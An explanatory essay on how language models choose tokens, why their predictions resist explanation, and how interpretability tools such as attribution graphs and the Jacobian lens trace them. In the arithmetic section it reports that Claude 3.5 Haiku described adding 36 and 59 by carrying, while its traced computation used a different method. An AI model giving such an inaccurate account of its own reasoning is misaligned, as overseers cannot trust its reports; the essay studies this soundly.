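# Why language models' predictions and hallucinations are hard to understand, and the case for explaining them

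## How a language model chooses its next word

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in some words, computes a probability for every item that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way. Even the companies that build the models find it hard to explain those answers. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, reports that researchers still have to treat the models largely as black boxes, which work very well for reasons that remain elusive.

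A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to understand partly because models produce false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs by its internal computation. Both subjects depend on what happens between a prompt and the next word, which a short example can illustrate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

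### From text to vectors

Before a model predicts anything, software splits the text into tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model takes in and produces, and it can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, an online tool for inspecting models, shows the Dallas prompt as Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, receives it. Each word is one token, the colon is another, and a marker indicates the start of the text.

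Rarer words are split into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "Leiden", which becomes "Lei" and "den", while "beautiful" stays whole. This is a compromise, because a vocabulary with an entry for every word would be impractically large and still lack new words, while a vocabulary of single letters, though tiny, would turn every text into a very long sequence. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance.

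The model then looks up a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. Training produces these vectors, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar ones. For instance, "coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink" and "brew", so their vectors are close together. The word "the" occurs twice in the Dallas prompt and has the same vocabulary entry both times. The model also uses information about each token's position to keep track of word order.

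### Through the layers

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron.

Attention moves information between positions. As Greco (2026), in *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws*, points out, it is the only place in the network where tokens interact at all. The model multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to obtain a "query", a "key" and a "value". It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions. In symbols, position *i* receives

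Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(Q xᵢ · K xⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Q xᵢ · K xₗ).

Here xᵢ is the vector at position *i*, and Q, K and V are the three matrices. The operation makes a word's vector depend on its context, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about withdrawing money and a different one in a sentence about a swimmer on a river. A layer usually runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices.

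In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" therefore receives nothing from "Dallas", which comes later. Only the last word, "is", can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next word from the vector at that position.

The multi-layer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons, works on each position separately and refines what attention has brought there. Both parts add their results to the existing vector and leave the old contents in place. If h stands for the vector and F for everything a layer computes, then

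h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + F(h before the layer).

The final vector is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's models, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix produces a prediction of the next token. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for the Dallas prompt, the model gets from "is" to "Austin" partly by using an internal representation of Texas.

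A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model turns input into output, such as the entries of the matrices Q, K and V. The largest models have trillions of weights, according to Gan and colleagues. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt changes the activations from that word onwards but leaves every weight the same.

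A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues build their explanations out of features, though they concede that the definition of a feature is still fuzzy.

### From scores to a word

The last multiplication yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so the model converts them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

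pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token *i*, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally near 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Next token | Score | exp(score) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 5 | 148.4 | 83% | 58% |
| Dallas | 3 | 20.1 | 11% | 21% |
| Houston | 2 | 7.4 | 4% | 13% |
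| the | 1 | 2.7 | 2% | 8% |

The exponentials add up to 178.6, so the probability of "Austin" is 148.4 divided by 178.6, or 0.83. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to all four would not change the probabilities. A gap of 2 makes "Austin" about 7.4 times as likely as "Dallas". A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the ratio to about 2.7. Temperatures below 1 widen the gap, and at 0.5 the probability of "Austin" rises to 98 per cent.

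The program then picks one token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it would print "Dallas" in about 11 out of 100 runs. Operators often shorten the list of possible tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with a threshold of 90 per cent would both leave only "Austin" and "Dallas" and raise the probability of "Austin" to 88 per cent. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the computation up to the probabilities is deterministic, but the output may still vary from run to run unless the operator always takes the most likely token or fixes the seed of the random number generator.

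The program appends the drawn token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. If it had drawn "Dallas" instead of "Austin", the model would have computed the rest of its answer from a text in which the capital of Texas is Dallas. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Austin" has a probability of 83 per cent and a full stop after it has a probability of 90 per cent, the two together have a probability of about 75 per cent.

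Models can use this loop to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is separate from any unwritten steps that the layers carry out while computing a single token.

### What the reader does not see

A person using a chatbot normally sees only the drawn tokens, not the other candidates or the probabilities, which are sometimes more interesting. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, questions like the Dallas one and recorded the five most likely next tokens while altering one group of neurons at a time. In one of their tables, "Austin" had a probability close to 100 per cent, a much more lopsided result than the invented scores above. When they altered a group tied to Las Vegas and asked for California's capital, the model gave "Sacramento" 93 per cent and "Los", presumably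 the start of "Los Angeles", 3 per cent.

The result for Georgia was much less clear-cut. When only a group of neurons tied to Warwick, a city in Rhode Island, was altered, "Georgia" had a probability of 63 per cent and "Atlanta" 34 per cent. A user would have seen one of these words, with no sign that the other could easily have been chosen instead. These figures don't translate directly into the chance of a right answer, because they are probabilities of single tokens and an answer can start in many ways. "Georgia" might be a mistake, or it might be the beginning of "Georgia's capital is Atlanta".

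In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" was "basketball", at 72.8 per cent. When the name was changed to Michael Batkin, a fictional person, the most likely token was "golf", at 12.1 per cent. If the program always takes the most likely token, both sentences end in the name of a sport, and the reader can't see that "golf" had a much lower probability.

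### Where the weights come from

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, developers run the model over text, often trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, and have it predict each next token. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) stresses that training counts the errors at every position, not just at the end. A sentence about Dallas therefore also trains the model to predict "of" after "the capital".

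The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the probabilities from the table, the penalty is 0.19 if the text continues with "Austin" and 2.19 if it continues with "Dallas". An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the total penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Because predictions are scored against the text, a page that names the wrong capital pushes the weights towards predicting the wrong capital.

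During training, the model receives the real next token after each prediction, even if its own prediction was poor, whereas in ordinary use it has to build on its own output.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes an awkward assistant. A base model tends to follow a question mark with a line break, so the Gemma experiment used unfinished sentences instead of questions. Post-training, which Van Duijn and colleagues describe as a series of stages, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised finetuning, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. Preference tuning comes next. In its best-known form, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. For mathematics and code,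 an automatic checker can replace human judgement and give a reward of +1 or −1.

Developers hope that preference tuning will, among other things, reduce hallucinations. It is unclear how deeply post-training changes a model. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with post-training only finding a good way to bring it out. There is some evidence that post-training alters more than tone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained model with its base model and reports that concepts such as safety concerns appear in the post-trained model's activations while it is still processing the user's message. The model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but after post-training those probabilities no longer estimate how often text on the web continues in a given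 way.

### Three things a person might want explained

Someone who asks for an explanation of the output "Austin" could be asking why language models in general behave as they do, why this model gave this output, or whether the output is true. These questions require different evidence, so answering one does not answer the others.

Explanations of models in general come from studying how they are trained and designed. Gan and colleagues review this research, including a finding that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and formulas that predict a model's error from the mixture of texts in its training data. The finding about storage could help explain why large models answer more geography questions than small ones, but not how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin".

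To explain a particular output, researchers have to find out which of the activations produced by the prompt affected the scores. They might find that the model combined "Texas" with "capital", or that it reproduced a familiar phrase from its training data. The explanation also has to include chance. If the draw had landed on "Dallas", which had a probability of 11 per cent, the correct explanation would be that the model gave "Austin" a higher probability but the random draw selected "Dallas".

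Anyone can check in an atlas whether Austin is the capital of Texas without knowing anything about vectors, but the atlas doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A full account of the model's computation would be just as possible for a wrong answer as for a right one. It could reveal a reason for doubt, such as the model having matched Dallas with the wrong state, but a researcher would still need to know some geography to recognise the error.

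## Why reading every number does not explain a prediction

Google lets anyone download Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher can read all of its weights and record every activation it computes for the Dallas prompt. Even with a complete and correct record, the researcher might have no idea why the model gave one city a higher probability than another. Opacity is the condition in which someone can inspect a system's parts but not understand why it gives a particular output.

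### Secrecy, expertise and size

People also call systems opaque for simpler reasons. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, looked at spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems and distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the technical skill to read it, or the system may be hard to follow even for an expert with full access, because of how machine learning works. Nothing in training favours results that a person could put into words. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's explanation of this third form as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

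Publishing a language model's numbers would end the secrecy, and a course in linear algebra would supply much of the missing expertise, but these are not enough to explain the model's predictions. Anthropic's researchers have full access to Claude and plenty of expertise, yet Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it produces the behaviour they see. By contrast, if a bank hides a three-line rule for refusing loans, anyone who obtains the rule will immediately understand a refusal.

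Size alone does not make a system hard to understand. Adding up a billion receipts by hand, at one a second, would take about 32 years, but the total would be easy to explain. Small systems can also be opaque. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The rules are easy to learn, but it is very hard to understand how a particular pattern arises from them.

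### Working out one token by hand

A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, since it uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 4,400 years for each token. Gemma splits the Dallas prompt into 11 tokens, counting the start marker. If the larger model split it the same way, the person would need almost 49,000 years to get from the prompt to "Austin".

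In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys gives a well-known definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce in practice.

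The definition fits the clerk's problem but doesn't fully describe it, because finishing the arithmetic sooner would not explain the answer. If all eight billion people on Earth could share the arithmetic evenly, they would finish a position in about 17 seconds, and none of them would know why the answer was "Austin". Creel makes the related point that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow as it happens, but people can examine it afterwards.

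Suppose the clerk lives long enough to finish and makes no mistakes. If the relevant elements are the individual calculations, the process is no longer opaque to the clerk in Humphreys's sense. But if someone asked why the model predicted "Austin" rather than "Dallas", the clerk could only reply that "Austin" scored higher and show the calculations that produced the scores.

Beisbart describes a similar character, a "super-scientist" called Susan who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next without knowing that the first fact is the reason for the second. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if something had been different. The clerk is in the same position. To find out what the model would predict for Oakland, the clerk would have to spend nearly 9,000 years redoing the arithmetic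 for "Oakland" and "is". Someone who understood the model's method could answer "Sacramento" immediately.

The clerk's record also doesn't name the concepts its numbers might represent. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Likewise, no number in the clerk's record is labelled "Texas", even if some pattern of numbers stands for Texas.

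Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is the most useful one for language models because it treats opacity as a matter of degree, so a partial explanation can reduce it, and because it allows the difficulty to have more than one cause.

A language model is harder to explain than a climate simulation. Beisbart discusses a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In principle, a scientist could explain that figure through the computer's circuits, through its calculations, or through the ocean and atmosphere that the program represents. The first two explanations are too long for anyone to know. The third is manageable, at least in outline, because scientists wrote the equations for the ocean and atmosphere, though understanding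 how the figure would change under different assumptions is still extremely demanding. Researchers studying a language model don't have the third explanation to start from. Nobody wrote equations about cities and their states, so researchers have to discover what the activations represent.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people may want about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how its code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. The clerk has a very full record of the run. Engineers can also read the code, which for a transformer is fairly short and mostly multiplies matrices, but they lack functional transparency. Creel points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms,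 one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Developers know only the first, which they wrote.

### How the method came to be so obscure

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Lindsey and colleagues compare this with biology, where the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. A programmer who writes a table of state capitals can say where it is and what it is for, but if training produces something that does the same job, there is no documentation of its location or purpose.

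Studying the training data does not solve this problem. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* distinguishes the opacity of a network's training from the opacity of its individual outputs. Whether a text changes a network depends on the network's current state, so two identical copies trained on the same texts in a different order are influenced by different examples. A list of all the texts a model was trained on therefore does not fully explain why it has the weights it has.

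Programs written by people can also be hard to understand. Creel describes climate models that programmers have patched over the years with fixes that worked but had no theoretical justification. These models may no longer follow the algorithm their programmers intended. A trained network might follow no neat algorithm at all, which would make it much harder to explain than a program whose documentation was lost.

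Predictions are also hard to explain because many mechanisms work at once. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut to "Austin" besides the route through Texas, and both contributed to the same score. A researcher who found only the shortcut would have a true but misleading explanation, and switching the shortcut off might not change the answer.

### Concepts that share neurons

The best-known reason language models are hard to understand is that a single neuron may help represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations.

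Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Draw the activation of one neuron along a horizontal axis and the other along a vertical axis, so that every pair of activations is a point on a flat sheet. There is room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- "Texas" is (1, 0)
- "Tuesday" is (−0.5, 0.87)
- "piano" is (−0.5, −0.87)

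To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that concept's direction and adds the results. If the text is only about Texas, the activations are 1 and 0, and the test for "Texas" gives 1. The tests for "Tuesday" and "piano" each give −0.5, because their directions are 120 degrees from the "Texas" direction and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. These nonzero results for absent concepts are called interference. A threshold that changes negative results to zero removes it here.

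| Concepts present | Activations | Tests for Texas, Tuesday, piano | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Texas and Tuesday | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

This arrangement works perfectly when only one concept is present. With two, the network can still identify which ones are present, but each appears at half strength. With three, they cancel out completely. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time. That is plausible for language, since few sentences mention Texas, Tuesdays and pianos together. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere only slightly.

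This arrangement makes the network hard for a person to read. The second neuron's activation is 0.87 for Tuesday and −0.87 for piano, and no sensible label covers both. In a study of a small language model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was the most natural unit for the network's computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers then began training a second network to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

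### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Several researchers now think this move away from neurons was a mistake. Nick Cammarata makes the broadest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped find one of the original examples of superposition, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. The essay retracts that interpretation because no later part of the model recovered the car feature from the dog neurons.

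Cammarata proposes instead that neurons expand from one pattern to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think that the neuron had two unrelated functions. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, a further 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

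Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. The figures also depend on counting each neuron's two poles separately. In the example above, "Tuesday" and "piano" would be on different poles of the second neuron, so each pole would appear to have only one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining what a neuron adds to the output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they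 sampled, though it could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

Neurons also seem to be a reasonably compact way to describe a computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from neurons need not be larger than those built from features extracted by a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could tell text that made the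 neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest version has far more neurons. Even if every one had a perfect label, reading the labels at one a second would take more than three days for a single token. That is far less than 4,400 years, but the reader would be somewhat like Susan, knowing the parts and still having to work out how they connect.

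The dispute is partly about where superposition happens. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the vector that passes from layer to layer, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, features could overlap fairly little in the neurons even though they overlap heavily in the vectors those neurons read and write.

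Researchers also cannot assume that each concept has its own direction in those vectors. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the activations. In another experiment, two directions each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one. Some directions may still behave simply, but the experiments show that a label that is right at one strength may be wrong at another. This complicates any explanation that treats activations as a list of concepts, each present in some amount.

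The new evidence makes neurons look considerably more readable than they did in 2023. The 90 per cent figure is much less certain, because it comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a job. But even if the figure is right, a model's predictions would still be hard to explain, because its mechanisms would be numerous, parallel and undocumented.

### "It just predicts the next token"

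Some people reply that there is nothing left to explain, because a language model just predicts the next token and "Austin" is the likely continuation.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, thought that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the level of representation and algorithm covers how it does so, and the level of implementation covers the physical machinery. A cash register computes sums, but saying "it just adds" leaves out whether it stores numbers in decimal or binary and whether it runs on cogs or chips.

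"It just predicts the next token" is a statement at the computational level, and the clerk's arithmetic belongs near the bottom, with the implementation. Neither describes the method the model uses, which belongs to the level in between. Creel notes that functional transparency resembles this middle level. At least three methods would produce "Austin" after the Dallas prompt. The model could have memorised the sentence, it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it could pick a well-known Texan city other than the one in the prompt. All three would receive the same low penalty on this sentence, so we can't tell from the task which one the model uses.

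The methods would give different results on other prompts. If the prompt named a small Texan town instead of Dallas, memorising the original sentence would not help. If it named Austin, choosing another city would fail, while the two-step method would still work. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared possible rhymes before it began a line of verse, contrary to the slogan's suggestion that a model considers only the next word.

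The slogan is somewhat useful as a warning that likely text isn't always true, but even as a description of the task, it fits a base model better than a chatbot.

### Reading a model as a speaker

People can usually explain each other's answers without examining neurons. If a friend says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, they assume that the friend knows where Dallas is and wants to answer correctly.

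The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended. An alarm clock is easy to predict from its design. For a language model, the physical stance is even more laborious than the clerk's arithmetic, and the design stance doesn't help much because the model's makers did not design its mechanisms. That leaves the intentional stance, which people take naturally when the output is fluent English.

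The intentional stance often works. Someone who supposes that Claude "believes" Dallas is in Texas will predict many of its answers correctly, and for Dennett that success is a large part of what justifies the stance. But it predicts less well where a model differs from a human speaker. If a friend said that Michael Batkin plays golf, we would naturally assume the friend had heard of him, but Gemma's "golf" was a low-probability guess about a fictional person. Random sampling can also make a model with fixed weights answer "Austin" on most days and "Dallas" on others, which would seem confused or dishonest in a person. Experiments have since measured how inaccurate people's expectations of models are.

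Introspection does not help much either, because people do not normally predict tokens. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports two experiments on how well people do it. One measured how often their first guess was right, and the other estimated how much probability they gave to the real continuation. On both measures, people did worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model by the standards of the time. The participants had far less practice at the task than any model gets in training, and ordinary reading rarely requires anyone to judge whether the next word is more likely to be "big" or "large", so these results do not mean that Ada understood the passages better than they did.

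## What researchers find when they trace a prediction

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces "Austin" and many other outputs. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features behind one prediction and how those features affect one another.

### Building an attribution graph

The method uses a second network, the replacement model, which has 30 million features in place of the neurons in Claude's multi-layer perceptrons. Researchers train these features to reproduce what the neurons do, with only a few active at a time. To label a feature, they read passages in which it is active. If the passages are about Houston, the Alamo and the Rio Grande, "Texas" might be a reasonable label.

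The replacement model copies Claude imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers calculate the gap between its activations and Claude's and add the gap back in as "error nodes". Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size gives some idea of how much the features have missed.

The researchers leave attention as it is. They record how much attention each position gave to the others when Claude processed the prompt, and hold those amounts fixed. The rest of attention is multiplication and addition, so it is easy to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. For instance, if the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. But the graph doesn't show why attention went where it did. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude gives the opposite of "small" in French, the graph left out a crucial step that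 seemed to work by redirecting attention.

Each active feature becomes a node in the graph, and each effect becomes an arrow. The complete graph is too complicated to read, so the researchers delete the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. They then manually group features with similar meanings and roles into a few labelled boxes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications are subjective.

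The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervene in Claude itself, for example by pushing the "Texas" features down to a negative multiple of their usual activation. They choose the labels and groups before seeing the results. The intervention method guarantees some agreement with the graph in the earlier layers, so they give the most weight to changes in what Claude writes. The method for tracing predictions gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the three cases below are among the successes.

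### From Dallas to Austin

A model could produce "Austin" by several methods, and the graph showed two working in parallel, a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a two-step route. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group together promoted "Austin".

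When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the group for capitals hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for capitals, Claude completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. The model therefore seems to represent the state separately from the kind of answer needed.

In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another inside the model. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised sentence about Dallas would not have produced that answer. Swaps also worked with places that are not US states, but some of the new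 features had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit the mechanism less well.

The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much that step contributed to the original answer, because the shortcut also promoted "Austin".

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected, as a reader naturally would, that Claude reached the end of the line before looking for a word that rhymed and made sense.

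Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons in the middle of the line, which helped produce the word "like".

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also suppressed both rhymes and activated a "green" feature from another poem, which affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", 70 per cent of the time. One poem about "a bot named Claude" continued "who tried to be helpful and green". In a poem about rain, inserting "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare".

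It is less clear how often Claude plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The replacement model may have missed them in the rest, or Claude may sometimes improvise. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how often Claude plans, because it measures how often Claude uses a word that the researchers inserted.

### Adding 36 and 59

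When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it did so the way people usually do, by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. The trace showed that it used a different method.

To find out what the features did, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Some features responded to the approximate size of the numbers, and others to their last digits. For 36 + 59, two paths ran side by side:

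- A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two rough clues together give the exact answer. Neither path involves carrying a 1.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contain no obvious sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which Claude predicted the year 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This suggests that Claude used addition to predict the year, though a reader would probably have guessed that it remembered the date.

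The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and Claude had to predict when it would end. The researchers could not explain how Claude recognises that such different texts call for addition.

### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs require a large second network and a lot of interpretation by hand. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a vector from the middle of a model into a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

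A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. Here the input is the vector h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the vector at the final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

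Each layer has its own J. To read a vector h at that layer, the researchers multiply it by J and then treat the result like the model's final vector:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

W is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and "norm" is a standard rescaling step. If each vector were a single number, and raising an activation by 0.01 raised the final number by 0.02 in one text and 0.04 in another, the slopes would be 2 and 4, and J would be their average, 3. An activation of 0.5 would then become 1.5 before rescaling and scoring.

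The average matters because an activation can have effects specific to one text. In a question about legs, strengthening the "spider" activation slightly makes the answer "8" more likely. Averaged across a thousand unrelated texts, that effect should mostly disappear, leaving the general tendency of "spider" activations to make the model say "spider".

Without J, the formula becomes the logit lens, an older method that reads every layer as if it were the last. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in earlier layers.

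*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers gave words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

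Gurnee and colleagues also swapped concepts in the model's activations, because a readout alone doesn't show that the model uses a concept. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the lens showed "fight" at the start of a line of verse, and replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light". This result, from a different method and a newer model, supports the earlier finding about rhymes.

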